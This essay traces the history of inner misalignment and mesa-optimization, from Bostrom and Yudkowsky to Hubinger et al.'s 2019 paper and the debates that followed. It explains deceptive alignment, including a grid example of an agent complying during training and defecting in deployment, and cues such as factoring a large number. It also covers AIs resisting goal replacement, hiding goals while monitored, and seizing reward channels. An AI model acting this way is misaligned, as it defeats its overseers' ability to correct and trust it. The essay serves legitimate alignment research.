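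To love someone, a person needs the concepts of a person and of well-being, neither of which DNA encodes directly. They also need some mechanism that forms values around these concepts rather than around others they have learned, such as a flowerpot or a corkscrew. This is close to the puzzle of the red doors, where something also has to determine which of many learned concepts the goal attaches to.

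Developers might try to build a mechanism of this kind into an AI, an approach Bostrom calls associative value accretion. He thinks the human mechanism would be difficult to copy because it took evolution a very long time to produce and is probably closely fitted to human brains. He adds in an endnote that even an AI with a human-like mechanism would need something like a human upbringing, and that subtle differences in innate dispositions can lead to very different reactions to the same event. According to the table at the end of the chapter, a bad approximation of the human mechanism may produce an AI that "generalizes differently than humans do" and so acquires "unintended final goals" (p. 207).

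Bostrom's passage on value accretion is the closest in the book to inner misalignment in its wording. The developers set up a learning process, and through its experiences the AI ends up with final goals that nobody wrote, so the failure is not a misstated goal. But the lack of a stated goal also makes the fit imperfect, because inner misalignment needs a training objective for the learned goal to depart from, and value accretion as Bostrom describes it has no score to maximise. He also blames the failure on a fault in the mechanism that the developers built, whereas the 2019 claim was that a system could acquire the wrong goal even if there was nothing wrong with the objective.

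An AI that wants to fulfil its present goals has a reason to switch off whatever keeps changing them. Bostrom also worries that it might do this at the wrong time, since developers would need it to happen after the AI had acquired the right values but before unintended ones overwrote them. He suggests that people don't try to switch off whatever changes their own goals partly because "utility maximiser" is a poor description of them. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 20*, a commenter asked why an AI should fit the description so much better. If it didn't, it might never lock in its goals this way, and further experience could go on changing them.

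### The right goal, installed too late

Motivational scaffolding is a plan to give the AI simple temporary goals, wait until it can represent more complicated ones, and then replace the temporary goals with the ones the developers want (pp. 191–192). The AI has a reason to resist the replacement, because the temporary goals are its final goals while it has them. Bostrom suggests limiting its ability to scheme in the meantime, or including among the temporary goals a willingness to let programmers replace them. But he warns that the AI may become too powerful too soon and prevent the replacement, by force or by "quiet subversion". It may also develop an internal structure that is opaque and hard to alter.

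So a developer could have the right goal and still fail to give it to the AI. Bostrom evidently thought that stating the goal was only part of the problem. He makes a similar point about value learning, in which an AI has to infer from evidence what values it should pursue. Such an AI might know exactly what people meant and still be indifferent to their words (p. 196). But he doesn't explain how it would become indifferent, and in the case of scaffolding, the developers wrote the surviving goal themselves.

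Later in the chapter, Bostrom describes how goals could go wrong even when no one has to state them. Developers start with well-motivated digital minds, such as detailed copies of human brains, and make them more intelligent in small steps. An enhancement might corrupt their motives, so minds that haven't yet received it examine those that have (p. 203). Bostrom warns that subtle flaws could still accumulate and become apparent only once the minds are superintelligent, and that human-level minds might hide some of their goals while being monitored (p. 204). Here, a process meant to improve ability changes goals as a side effect. This would be inner misalignment if the process were training on a sound objective, but he doesn't discuss that case.

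The table shows how near each passage comes, with page numbers from the first edition.

| Passage | What Bostrom claims | Nearness to inner misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Treacherous turn (pp. 116–119) | An AI with bad goals may behave well until nobody can stop it. | Distant. He explains why tests miss a bad goal but not how training could produce one. |
| Tool-AI search (pp. 151–158) | A powerful search may return unintended solutions or start planning like an agent. | Fairly near. There is an optimiser inside a search, but it serves the search's own aim. |
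| Birth control (p. 164) | Drives that once led people to reproduce as much as possible no longer do so. | Near in structure, but he doesn't apply it to AI. |
| Evolutionary selection (pp. 187–188) | The winner may satisfy the criterion but not people's expectations. | Distant. The criterion is wrong, which is outer misalignment. |
| Reinforcement learning, main text (pp. 188–189) | The learner's final goal stays fixed as maximising reward. | Opposed. Training objective and goal are the same. |
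| Reinforcement learning, endnote (pp. 290–291) | An agent with a different goal may mimic a reward-seeker. | Very near, but he treats it as an exception and sees no danger in it. |
| Value accretion (pp. 189–190, 207) | An AI may generalise differently from people and acquire unintended final goals. | Very near, but there is no training objective for the goal to depart from. |
| Motivational scaffolding (pp. 191–192) | An AI may keep its temporary goals and block their replacement. | Fairly near. The right goal never gets in, but the developers wrote the one that stays. |
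| Enhanced digital minds (pp. 203–204) | Improvements in ability may corrupt goals without anyone noticing. | Fairly near, but the change doesn't come from training on an objective. |

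## 2007 to early 2019: the idea outside the book, from evolution's example to optimization daemons

The birth-control example that Bostrom used in passing was already familiar to people who worried about AI. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, took its general point from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who held that organisms carry out the adaptations they inherited and do not aim at reproduction as such. Fifty thousand years ago, a liking for sugar and fat led people to the scarcest food they needed. People still have that liking now that ice cream is cheap, and overeating may even leave them with fewer children. They have it because ancestors who had it left more descendants, but nothing in a taste bud refers to descendants. Yudkowsky remarks that anyone who really aimed to spread their genes would never eat a cookie unless they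 were starving.

Like birth control, this is an example of learning the wrong goal, if reproductive success is treated as a training objective. The essay is about organisms, though, and doesn't mention AI.

Two days later, in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky asked why natural selection hadn't produced creatures that cared only about their genes. Such creatures would eat because they knew that food helped them reproduce, and they wouldn't use condoms. He answered that animals had rewards such as pleasant tastes long before any of them could reason about distant consequences. When human ancestors began to plan, they planned how to get those rewards. This took a far smaller change than rebuilding the brain around genetic fitness, a concept nobody stated until the twentieth century. He wrote that the original focus on fitness "was not faithfully transmitted".

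But Yudkowsky blames this above all on evolution's stupidity. He says a human engineer who had just invented a planner would have written the goal into it directly and avoided the problem. That is reassuring if programmers write an AI's goal, but much less so if they train a neural network, because gradient descent, like evolution, can't write in a goal directly and only makes small changes to what is already there. Yudkowsky doesn't make that comparison in the essay.

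### Early applications to AI

Wei Dai had applied the example to AI four years earlier, on the last day of 2003, in a message to the SL4 mailing list that he reprints in *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment*. He asked why people are not faithful servants of their genes, and what builders of friendly AI might learn from that. In his account, built-in desires and beliefs absorbed in childhood kept people loyal to their genes, but birth control got around the desires, and rival ideas spread by print and later technologies were wearing down the beliefs. He expected a superintelligence to get around any desires its makers had hardwired just as easily.

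Dai's AI therefore starts with the goals its makers intended and later stops pursuing them. He worried about whether goals would last and didn't discuss how training might produce the wrong ones.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, came closer in a short list of things that could go wrong. One AI on the list has a reward button as its fixed goal and fills the solar system with ever larger records of its total reward. Its reward and goal are the same thing, as they later were in Bostrom's account of reinforcement learning. Another AI, trained to make people smile, "may acquire a utility function" that tiny smiley faces would satisfy. This goal comes from training and may not be the one the trainers intended. Yudkowsky gives the case one sentence and doesn't say whether the fault lies in training for smiles or in the goal the AI learned from that training.

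### Tanks and smiles

Yudkowsky (2007) returned to smiles at greater length in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter written for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which was published in 2008. Bostrom was an editor of the book, so he almost certainly knew the argument. The chapter distinguishes philosophical failure, in which people build an AI to do the wrong thing, from technical failure, in which the code doesn't do what its programmers think it does.

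His example of technical failure is a story about the US Army. Researchers wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, so they took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each set, and it then classified the other half perfectly. But the Pentagon found that the network did no better than chance on new photographs. The tank pictures had all been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Testing on the held-back photographs couldn't reveal this, because the weather matched the labels there too.

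The incident may never have happened. Yudkowsky says in a note to *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), which reuses material from the chapter, that he couldn't find a first-hand report. The story still works as an illustration, because any classifier can learn a feature that happens to correlate with the labels. The labels in the story were correct, and the network learned the wrong feature from them. But a program that sorts photographs has no goal, so the story isn't an example of inner misalignment.

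Yudkowsky took a goal from a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. In 2001, Hibbard had suggested training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then building the result into more powerful machines as their innate values. Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained to tell smiles from frowns would also count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. If so, a superintelligence with that network for its values might cover the galaxy in molecular smiley faces. While the AI was still weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so the design would seem to work. Bostrom credits this point to Yudkowsky in an endnote.

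The smiles example contains both kinds of failure, one in each machine. The first machine gets correct labels and learns a category that is too broad, as the tank network did. The powerful machine then receives that category as its goal and pursues it faithfully, so its own failure is outer misalignment. (Smiles are also a poor stand-in for happiness, which would be an outer failure even if the first machine recognised them perfectly.)

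Hibbard saw a draft and objected in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of acting on them, with a particular type of neural network. He also insisted, in a passage Yudkowsky quotes in *Magical Categories* (2008), that his recogniser would be more accurate than people and so wouldn't mistake molecular pictures for smiling faces.

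Yudkowsky answered that a network the size of a galaxy would have learned the same thing from the same tank photographs. The network's answer is foolish only compared with what the programmers intended, and they had given it only the photographs. This point is correct but limited. Hibbard could fairly have replied that a better set of photographs would have separated tanks from clouds. That is also correct, but it helps only with the differences that someone thinks to include.

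The philosopher Colin Allen raised another objection in a comment on the 2012 version. He remembered hearing the tank story more than 25 years before, and wrote that if the advice was not to rely on "backprop", it was hardly news. Developers still train nearly all leading AI systems with backpropagation, the calculation behind gradient descent. Allen also complained that Yudkowsky went straight to superhuman AI without explaining how anyone would build it. The omission mattered for the later argument because how a system is built determines whether developers write its goal or the system learns it.

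In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky recalls persuading a would-be AI developer that he "couldn't just find the right fitness metric for an evolutionary algorithm". Yudkowsky may have meant that no one could find the right metric, which is an outer alignment problem, or that the right metric wouldn't be enough, which is the claim Bostrom's book lacks.

### Learning values from examples

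The first works after the book still described an AI with a separate component for its goal. In *The Value Learning Problem*, a MIRI technical report, Soares (2015) imagines a system that models the world, rates possible outcomes and takes the action that leads to the outcome it rates highest. The system learns how to rate outcomes from labelled examples that people supply.

Suppose a system learns from correctly labeled examples that give high ratings to happy people and low ratings to people in pain. The simplest rule that fits the examples may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable, in which case the system builds mechanical puppets that say they are happy. The people choosing the examples could easily leave out puppets, because they wouldn't think they needed to show that puppets don't count.

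Soares suggests that the system should notice when its examples leave a question open and ask its operators, but the examples leave countless questions open. He imagines a system that asks about wind patterns one week and differences in elevation the next, and asks whether brains are necessary only long after the programmers have lost interest. Correcting the system later may not be easy either. If it already values puppets, it might predict that more examples would make it rate puppets lower, and therefore remove the part of itself that learns from examples.

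Soares attributes this wrong learned goal to ambiguous data, which can produce it even when every label is correct. The example goes further than the tank story because the system acts on what it has learned. Still, its designers built the planner and decided where the ratings would go, so only the ratings come from training. He mentions contraceptives to illustrate Bostrom's point that understanding what a designer intended doesn't create a motive to do it. He also follows Bostrom in expecting a sufficiently intelligent reinforcement learner to seize its reward channel.

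In 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues moved the discussion to ordinary machine learning in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They separated accidents that come from a wrong objective from accidents that can happen even when the formal objective is right. The second kind can result from distributional shift, in which a system meets situations unlike those it was trained on. For instance, a robot that learned to clean offices might use methods that are dangerous in a factory.

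This paper contains only part of the idea. It covers failures after a distributional shift, like the red-seeking agent's in the maze, but Amodei and colleagues were mainly concerned with systems that make confident mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. The cleaning robot may cause harm in a factory because it doesn't know what is dangerous there, even if its only goal is clean floors.

### Optimizers that nobody meant to build

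The missing piece was a planner produced by training. Yudkowsky described one in *Optimization daemons*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. He argued that a system optimized hard enough by another process may become an optimizer with its own goals, which he called a daemon. Natural selection had done this when it produced human brains, whose goals diverged from reproduction once people began to share ideas and their abilities grew quickly.

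Yudkowsky imagines a very capable AI that heavily optimises one of its own internal systems. A daemon emerges in that system and takes over the whole AI. Its goal, which neither the developers nor the original AI chose, is to maximise something that once correlated with available computer memory. Yudkowsky adds that people turned out kinder than natural selection, but that this gives no reason to expect the same of an AI's daemons.

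To rule daemons out, he wants at least one of four conditions to hold wherever anything is being optimised:

- the pressure is known to be too weak to create one;
- the space of possible results is too limited to contain one;
- the AI understands the danger well enough to avoid creating separate reasoners;
- any reasoners it does create share all its goals and safety properties.

He thought the first condition seemed true of every system then in existence, but that nobody could claim to know this. For the second, he suggested that a three-layer network with no feedback connections and fewer than a trillion neurons would be safe however hard anyone optimised it. He gives no derivation for either claim. The modern networks people worry about have many more layers, so his second claim doesn't cover them.

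LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* dates the entry to "probably in 2016" and lists two posts that Jessica Taylor wrote at MIRI in February 2017. In one she asked whether daemons would be a problem even for an ideal agent, and in the other she argued that a maximally efficient agent would probably have defences against them. The page also quotes Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then working on ways to make trained systems safe, who granted provisionally that daemons would be catastrophic "if you couldn't train robust models". By then the danger was seen as a problem with training, to be addressed by better training methods.

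Christiano had also found a strange version of the problem in pure theory. In a 2016 essay, "What does the universal prior actually look like?", he considered an idealised predictor that tries every possible computer program. Roughly speaking, it gives a sequence of data $x$ the weight

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,T(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-|p|},$$

where $T(p)$ is the output of program $p$ and $|p|$ is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so short programs count for most. Given more data, the predictor drops every program that got something wrong.

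Some short programs might simulate universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in a few of them. These beings could work out that someone elsewhere was using a predictor that favors short programs to make important decisions. They could then make their program's output match the real data for as long as that earned them influence, and afterwards change it to suit themselves. If their program was short enough, the predictor would give it a lot of weight. People call this the malign universal prior. There is nothing wrong with testing programs on how accurately they predict the data so far, but these beings would pass the test in order to gain influence.

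No one could run this predictor, because it would need unlimited computing power, and the argument also relies on guesses about which programs are short. The argument is therefore poor evidence about what real networks will do, but it does make it plausible that a search through a rich enough set of programs can find agents that do well on the test without caring about it.

Demski and Scott Garrabrant placed that problem in a wider theory in "Embedded Agency" (2018), a series on how an agent can reason about a world that contains it. One of their four main topics is subsystem alignment, the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working towards different ends. A designer may create such parts deliberately, or they may arise when the agent searches for something that works and finds another optimizer.

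### Loading the target

In January 2019, Richard Ngo published "Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety", which separated at least six reasons to worry about AI that people tended to treat as one. The first, that nobody can write down a function that captures human values, is close to Bostrom's main argument.

Ngo lists the target loading problem separately, which is that even if people knew exactly what they wanted a superintelligent agent to do, they wouldn't know how to make an agent that tried to do it. He cites the gap between human goals and genetic fitness, and adds that developers can give a neural network only a finite number of examples and rewards, from which it may extrapolate in ways no person would. He credits Soares with explaining the distinction to him. He presents the problem as more general than the inner optimizer problem because it doesn't require settling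 what counts as an optimizer.

This addresses the case in which a developer states the goal perfectly, which Bostrom's main argument does not cover. Ngo shows that the developer would still lack a method for giving the agent that goal, but this falls short of showing that the resulting agent would probably be dangerous.

Christiano offered part of that second step in "What failure looks like" in March 2019. Developers in effect search through many policies, or ways of behaving, and keep those that score well. Once policies understand the world well enough, one that seeks influence will also score well, because pleasing its trainers is a good way to gain influence. Christiano said he didn't know how often training would produce such policies, but he worried because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the intended goal is a much narrower target.

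Christiano's influence-seeker behaves much like the AI in Bostrom's treacherous turn, but Bostrom started with an AI that already had a bad goal. Christiano explains how training could select such an AI even if the training objective is exactly what the developers wanted.

Nobody seems to have put the argument that way before *Superintelligence*. The parts were available by 2014: the example from evolution, a network that learned the wrong thing from correct labels, and Yudkowsky's one sentence about an AI that acquires its goal in training. Dai, who made the comparison with evolution in 2003 and then largely forgot it, now thinks MIRI "probably reinvented" the idea around 2016. He remembers hearing people there talk about inner and outer alignment and thinking the idea was new.

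## 2019: the paper that named mesa-optimization and inner alignment

In June 2019, Hubinger and colleagues published their paper on learned optimization, with support from MIRI. They replaced the term "optimization daemon" with "mesa-optimizer" because they thought the old term was misleading: it came from discussions about humans and evolution, and it made a trained program sound like a person. They gave "mesa" as the Greek for "below", the opposite of "meta". A meta-optimizer tunes a learning algorithm from one level above, while a mesa-optimizer is one level below because the learning algorithm produces it.

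### Two optimizers

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what people made a system for from what the system itself aims at, if it aims at anything. They borrow Daniel Filan's example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle because somebody searched for a design that would, not because the cap tries to. Most image classifiers are like the cap. Gradient descent has adjusted them until they make few mistakes, but they don't search for ways to make fewer.

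The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent meets this definition, since it searches through possible weights for a network that scores well on the training objective. The network it finds may also search, perhaps by predicting the results of several plans and choosing the one it rates highest. In that case, the learning algorithm is called the base optimizer and the network is called the mesa-optimizer. The criterion the network uses to rate plans is its mesa-objective.

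The mesa-objective is whatever criterion happened to produce good behaviour in training, rather than something developers write. The mesa-optimizer is the network itself, not a second agent hidden inside it. Researchers had already built search into some networks by hand. TreeQN, for example, looks ahead through a tree of possible future states before choosing an action. "Risks from Learned Optimization" raises the concern that training might produce something similar in a network whose designers didn't design it to search.

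The paper calls what a system appears to be aiming at, judging only by what it does, its behavioural objective. It defines this as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a method of working out a reward from behaviour, would recover. Every object has a behavioural objective, though it may be trivial. The bottle cap's is to behave like a bottle cap, which doesn't help predict anything. The mesa-objective is the one the system actually uses to choose, so only systems that search have one.

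If the red-seeking agent in the maze plans its routes, its mesa-objective is to reach something red. An observer couldn't tell from the training mazes alone whether the agent was seeking doors or red things, but would conclude it was seeking red things after watching it everywhere. This agent is pseudo-aligned because its objective agrees with the training objective on the training data but not beyond it. If the two objectives agreed in every kind of maze, the agent would be robustly aligned, in the paper's terms.

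### When search is worth the cost

Training does not favor a network that searches if simpler rules work as well. For example, a few rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. In chess and Go, the best programs of the time relied on a search procedure that programmers had written, guided by evaluations the programs had learned. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that an ordinary network trained to play chess that well would have to learn something like that search procedure itself.

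They illustrate the general point with a small model. Suppose a system will face $N$ kinds of situation, each of which calls for completely different behaviour. Training can apply a total of $P$ bits of optimization, where one bit is enough to cut the set of candidates in half. It can spend these bits on ready-made responses, but it has to divide them among all $N$ situations. Or it can spend some of them on building a searcher that contributes $x$ bits of its own in whichever situation it meets. Building that searcher costs $f(x)$ bits. Each situation then receives its share of what is left plus the searcher's contribution, so the best amount of search is

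$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x}\;\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x,$$

where $f(x)$ cannot exceed $P$.

The paper gives no numbers, but as an example, let $P=100$ and $f(x)=x^2$, so that each extra bit of search uses more of the budget than the last. Setting the derivative to zero gives $x=N/2$, and the budget limits $x$ to at most 10.

| Kinds of situation ($N$) | Best amount of search ($x^*$) | Bits per situation with that much search | Bits per situation with no search |
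|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

With two kinds of situation, search hardly helps. With 20 or more, training does best by putting everything into the searcher, because ready-made responses have to cover too many cases and a searcher can work on whichever case is in front of it. "Risks from Learned Optimization" uses the same reasoning to explain why a plant can rely on fixed responses tuned by evolution, while an animal that behaves in more complicated ways has to work out some of its behaviour as it goes.

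The paper describes this as a toy model with questionable assumptions. One assumption is especially generous to search, because with $f(x)=x^2$ a very small amount of search takes almost no bits. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and half a search procedure may be useless, a problem the paper discusses under the name of reachability. Suppose instead that any search takes 60 bits before it contributes anything, so that $f(x)=60+x^2$ whenever $x$ is above zero. With 10 kinds of situation, the best searcher then gives only 6.5 bits per situation, while the ready-made responses give 10. With 20, the searcher gives about 6.3 and the ready-made responses give 5. Varied environments still favour search, but how varied they must be depends on how many bits search takes before it helps, which the model leaves open.

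Other features of training could make a network more or less likely to learn to search. A procedure for solving any maze is shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze, so a preference for simple networks favours search. So does a task that involves predicting people, because people plan, and a network that has learned to model planning might use the same machinery to plan. Memory also favours search, since a search can then run over many steps. A limit on the network's computing time favours ready-made responses instead. Developers could also make learned search less likely by training many narrow systems instead of one general one, or by writing the search procedure themselves so that the network has less need to learn one.

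This analysis covers how much search the network does, which the model measures as $x$, but not which objective guides that search. A planner whose objective is to reach doors would get the same $x$ as one whose objective is to reach red things.

### Why the objective could be a different one

Hubinger and colleagues summarise the relation between the two objectives in a pair of equations:

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right],\qquad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\mid\theta)\right].$$

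The equation on the left describes ordinary training, in which only behaviour counts. On the right, the network selects the behaviour that scores best on its own objective, under the idealised assumption that it optimises perfectly. The mesa-objective $O_{\text{mesa}}$ can affect which network training selects only through the network's behaviour.

Many objectives may therefore do equally well, even when the data contain enough information to separate them. In the paper's example, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The agent gets a reward when the lamp turns on. An agent that wants the lamp lit and one that wants to press the button will both press it as often as they can. The reward arrives ten seconds after the press, so its timing shows that it is for the lamp, not the press. But training compares only the agents' actions, which are the same.

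"Risks from Learned Optimization" concludes that most mesa-optimizers that do well in training will be pseudo-aligned, because many objectives fit the data by accident and only one was intended. This argument is weak on its own. The number of wrong objectives is little guide to how often training will find one, unless training is about as likely to reach each of them as the right one. If the training process strongly favored the intended objective, training could usually find it even if many others fit the data.

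The paper does give reasons to think that training, if it favors any objective, might favor a wrong one. There are so many wrong objectives that some will probably be simpler than the right one, and they may also be quicker to use. If evolution had given children the single aim of spreading their genes, a child would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain just avoids it. A network that pursues a proxy, meaning something that usually goes along with the training objective, needs to understand only how its actions affect the proxy. To pursue the training objective itself, it would also need to understand how the two are connected. Gradient descent changes a network gradually, so the network may learn to pursue the proxy first.

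*Risks from Learned Optimization* acknowledges that it is uncertain how well this carries over from evolution. Early humans couldn't observe DNA, so evolution would have needed a lot of resources to build the concept into them. A network's inputs may contain plenty of information about what its training rewards, so representing the right objective may take fewer resources. The paper calls the comparison with evolution evocative but says it wouldn't survive intense scrutiny.

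"Risks from Learned Optimization" sorts the ways a system could be pseudo-aligned, using a cleaning robot for most of its examples. Two of them illustrate proxy alignment. In one, the robot wants to sweep dusty floors as often as possible, and clean floors are a side effect. This works in training, but if the robot later finds a way to scatter the dust again, it will do so to have more to sweep. In the other, the robot wants dust in its vacuum cleaner, and cleaning the floor is a means to get it. If it later finds that the soil in a potted plant is easier to collect, it will vacuum that up instead.

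In approximate alignment, the network has room only for a rough copy of the training objective, and the differences show in unusual cases. In suboptimality alignment, the robot's goal is for as little stuff as possible to exist, and it cleans well only because it wrongly believes that the dirt it picks up is destroyed. It will stop once it learns that the dirt still exists. Bostrom's AI, whose goal was to please its sponsor, also behaved well until it became clever enough to think of the electrodes. But its programmers wrote that goal, whereas the robot's goal came from training, and its programmers may have had nothing to correct in what they wrote.

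Developers could try to separate the objectives by looking for situations in which they disagree, such as mazes with blue doors. "Risks from Learned Optimization" suggests that this could help but would be hard for a complicated objective. Suppose that training reaches objectives more easily when they are shorter, measured in bits. There are about $2^k$ possible objectives shorter than $k$ bits, so each extra bit in the intended objective doubles the number of easier alternatives to rule out. Limiting computing time makes search less likely to appear, but if search appears anyway, the limit favours objectives that are quick to calculate, and those may be proxies.

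### Behaving well to avoid being changed

More training should normally correct a wrong objective gradually, because the network scores worse whenever that objective leads it to act wrongly. Hubinger and colleagues describe an exception, which they call deceptive alignment. A mesa-optimizer might learn what the training objective is and realise that training will change it if it scores badly. It would then have a reason to score well during training, so that it could keep its own objective and pursue it later.

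The paper gives the example of an agent that starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid. The training objective is to reach corner A, at the top left, in as few steps as possible, but the agent's own objective is to reach corner B, at the top right, in as many of its five runs as possible. The developers can modify the agent after each of the first two runs, which are training, but not after the last three, which are deployment. If the agent goes to B during training, the developers give it the training objective, and it goes to A from then on.

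Suppose the agent knows all of this. If it goes to B on either the first or the second training run, it reaches B only once in total. If it goes to A on both, nobody modifies it, and it reaches B on all three deployment runs. An agent that wants B therefore does best by going to A until training is over. With $n$ deployment runs, waiting gets it to B $n$ times instead of once, so waiting is better whenever $n$ is greater than one.

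The paper gives three conditions for this to happen:

1. The agent's objective extends past the next change to its weights. An agent that cared only about the present run would go straight to B, and training would correct it.
2. The agent can tell that training is selecting it for some objective, and has some idea what that objective is. Otherwise it has no reason to give up B now.
3. The agent expects the threat of modification to go away, because training will end or because it will be able to end the threat itself.

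"Risks from Learned Optimization" says it is unclear when training would encourage objectives that meet the first condition, but considers this most plausible where the task itself requires planning from one episode to the next. The second condition seems easier to meet. For example, a system that forecasts the share prices of technology companies might read about current AI to do its job and learn something about its own situation. The third condition concerns only what the agent expects, so an agent could behave deceptively while waiting for an opportunity that never comes.

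The grid shows that deception would be a sensible plan for such an agent. It doesn't show that training produces one, since the agent wants B from the start and already knows the rules. Bostrom's treacherous turn also begins with an AI that already has a bad goal. But Hubinger and colleagues also describe how an AI might reach that point. The network picks up a proxy early in training and learns about the training objective as it grows more capable. Further training may then replace the proxy with the right objective, or the network may come to understand the right objective as a fact about its surroundings while still wanting the proxy.

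In the second case, the network does everything the training objective rewards, for whatever reason, so gradient descent has little to correct. The network's own objective then "crystallizes", in the paper's term, and stays roughly as it was. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether the network works out what training rewards before training corrects its objective. Gradient descent changes the network only slightly after each mistake, and a network that can remember earlier episodes might learn faster than that. The agent in the grid faces a much harsher rule, under which a single visit to B replaces its whole objective.

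There is also a reason to expect training to favor honest networks. A deceptive network has to spend some of its computing power checking for a chance to stop cooperating, while a network whose objective is what training rewards can put all of it into the task. "Risks from Learned Optimization" suggests that the difference might be small on a hard task, but leaves the question open. It also describes a safer outcome that resembles deception from the outside, in which the network's objective comes to refer to its own understanding of the training objective. The paper calls this corrigible alignment and warns that a network that already understands the training objective might become deceptive first.

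If deception did arise, testing would be a poor way to find it. A deceptive network might behave as intended until it detected a sign that training was over, and developers could hardly remove every such sign. In the paper's example, the sign might be the factors of a number too large for anyone to have factored during training.

### The traditional problem and the new one

Hubinger and colleagues call outer alignment "the traditional problem" and treat inner alignment as a separate one. They say a mesa-optimizer could behave badly even if developers knew that optimizing the correct reward would be safe. Bostrom's main argument failed to reach its conclusion when the developer wrote down exactly the right goal. The paper describes how that developer's machine could still end up pursuing a different goal.

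The paper's definitions make the two problems independent, since a network can learn a bad training objective or fail to learn a good one. The paper connects the second failure to *Superintelligence* only in the extreme case, where it says a deceptive system's defection could lead to the kind of treacherous turn Bostrom described. It also borrows Christiano's scenario in which many AI systems fail together after people have come to depend on them.

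But "Risks from Learned Optimization" doesn't claim that any of this will probably happen. It expresses confidence that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, and says it is unknown whether future systems might. The conclusion calls the work "still only speculative" and leaves several possibilities open. Mesa-optimizers may be very unlikely, in which case there is no inner alignment problem in the paper's sense. They may be likely and hard to prevent, in which case developers have to solve both inner and outer alignment. Or they may be likely but preventable, in which case it would be best to prevent them.

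"Risks from Learned Optimization" points out that if the trained system isn't an optimizer, part of the outer problem might go away as well, because the system may not push a flawed objective to extremes. This would also matter for Bostrom's argument, in which the AI implants electrodes because it looks for the highest-scoring outcome it can bring about. A system that had only learned habits for making people happy might never consider electrodes, however badly its developers had defined happiness.

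The goal-conflict premise is a claim about what will *probably* happen. The paper describes how a conflict could arise without a mistake in the training objective, and some factors that would make this more or less likely. Using the paper to support the premise also requires an estimate of how often training will go wrong in this way, and a reason to think the resulting goals would be bad for people and not merely different from the intended ones.

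Demski, in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, thinks people who argue about the 2019 paper's stories misunderstand their purpose. He had met researchers who concluded that a system was safe because it didn't match the comparison with evolution, or because it was trained only to predict text. To him, the stories illustrate the problem that nobody can rule out misaligned mesa-optimizers. A rich enough set of possible programs contains some, and some of those score very well. A powerful search keeps only the few programs that score very well, so it may return a harmful one.

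Demski also explains why the obvious remedies don't work. Favoring simpler programs may not rule out a harmful planner. The planner has to represent a goal as well as the world, but an innocent program may already need most of the same parts if the world it predicts contains people who plan. Hubinger and colleagues had conjectured that the smallest circuit that solves a problem can't be a mesa-optimizer. Demski reports that by 2021 Hubinger and Vanessa Kosoy had each proposed a counterexample, though he doesn't regard either as conclusive.

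Demski is right if the aim is to guarantee safety, because a guarantee has to exclude even unlikely failures. But to support the word "probably", the argument about risk needs a fairly high chance of a harmful planner. Being unable to rule one out doesn't establish that, because the chance could be one in three or one in a million.

### Does a goal require a search?

In a 2021 interview on his podcast, AXRP, Filan asked Hubinger what optimization is. Hubinger replied that it is notoriously difficult to define, and mentioned the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. Under that stance, roughly, a system has a goal if assuming it has one is a good way to predict its behaviour. A thermostat or a chess program might qualify. The 2019 definition is stricter because it depends on what happens inside the system.

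Matthew Barnett objected to this definition in December 2019, in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow*. He argued that it excludes people, who were supposed to be the leading example of mesa-optimizers. In his view, a person making a decision usually considers three or four options at most, after habits and rules of thumb have already narrowed the choice, and there is no sign that the brain compares those options against an explicit objective. The definition also excludes some simple networks that seem to show the same failure. In a small game where keys usually led to reward, a network could learn to follow the wall until a key came into view and then head for it. Its behavior would appear to be aimed at getting keys, but it wouldn't be searching through anything.

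Barnett preferred the term "malign generalization", which was already in use. It refers to a system that developers train to do one thing but that does another after release, with results so bad that they would rather it had failed completely.

A co-author of the 2019 paper replied in the discussion that he was happy to drop the claim that trained systems are optimizers. For him, the main claim was that a system's own goals generally differ from the reward that selected it, whatever the right account of goals turns out to be. He didn't want to fall back to talking only about malign generalization, because that term doesn't mention goals. His position seems right for the argument about AI risk, because the goal-conflict premise is about goals and doesn't require any particular mechanism for pursuing them. A failure that involved no goal wouldn't support that premise.

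Another commenter thought that it doesn't matter whether a system searches all the time. He imagined a prisoner who spends 23 hours a day reading, exercising and talking to friends, and one hour planning his escape. This prisoner lives much like one who never plans to escape, but to the prison's designers he is nearly as dangerous as one who plans all day. Shah agreed about the danger but said the definition still matters because it affects which remedies people try. If a network has an explicit objective somewhere in its weights, researchers might find it and check it. If the network is mostly habits with a little planning, there may be no explicit objective to find. Shah thought it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would be optimizers in the paper's sense, though he expected them to have the wider problem.

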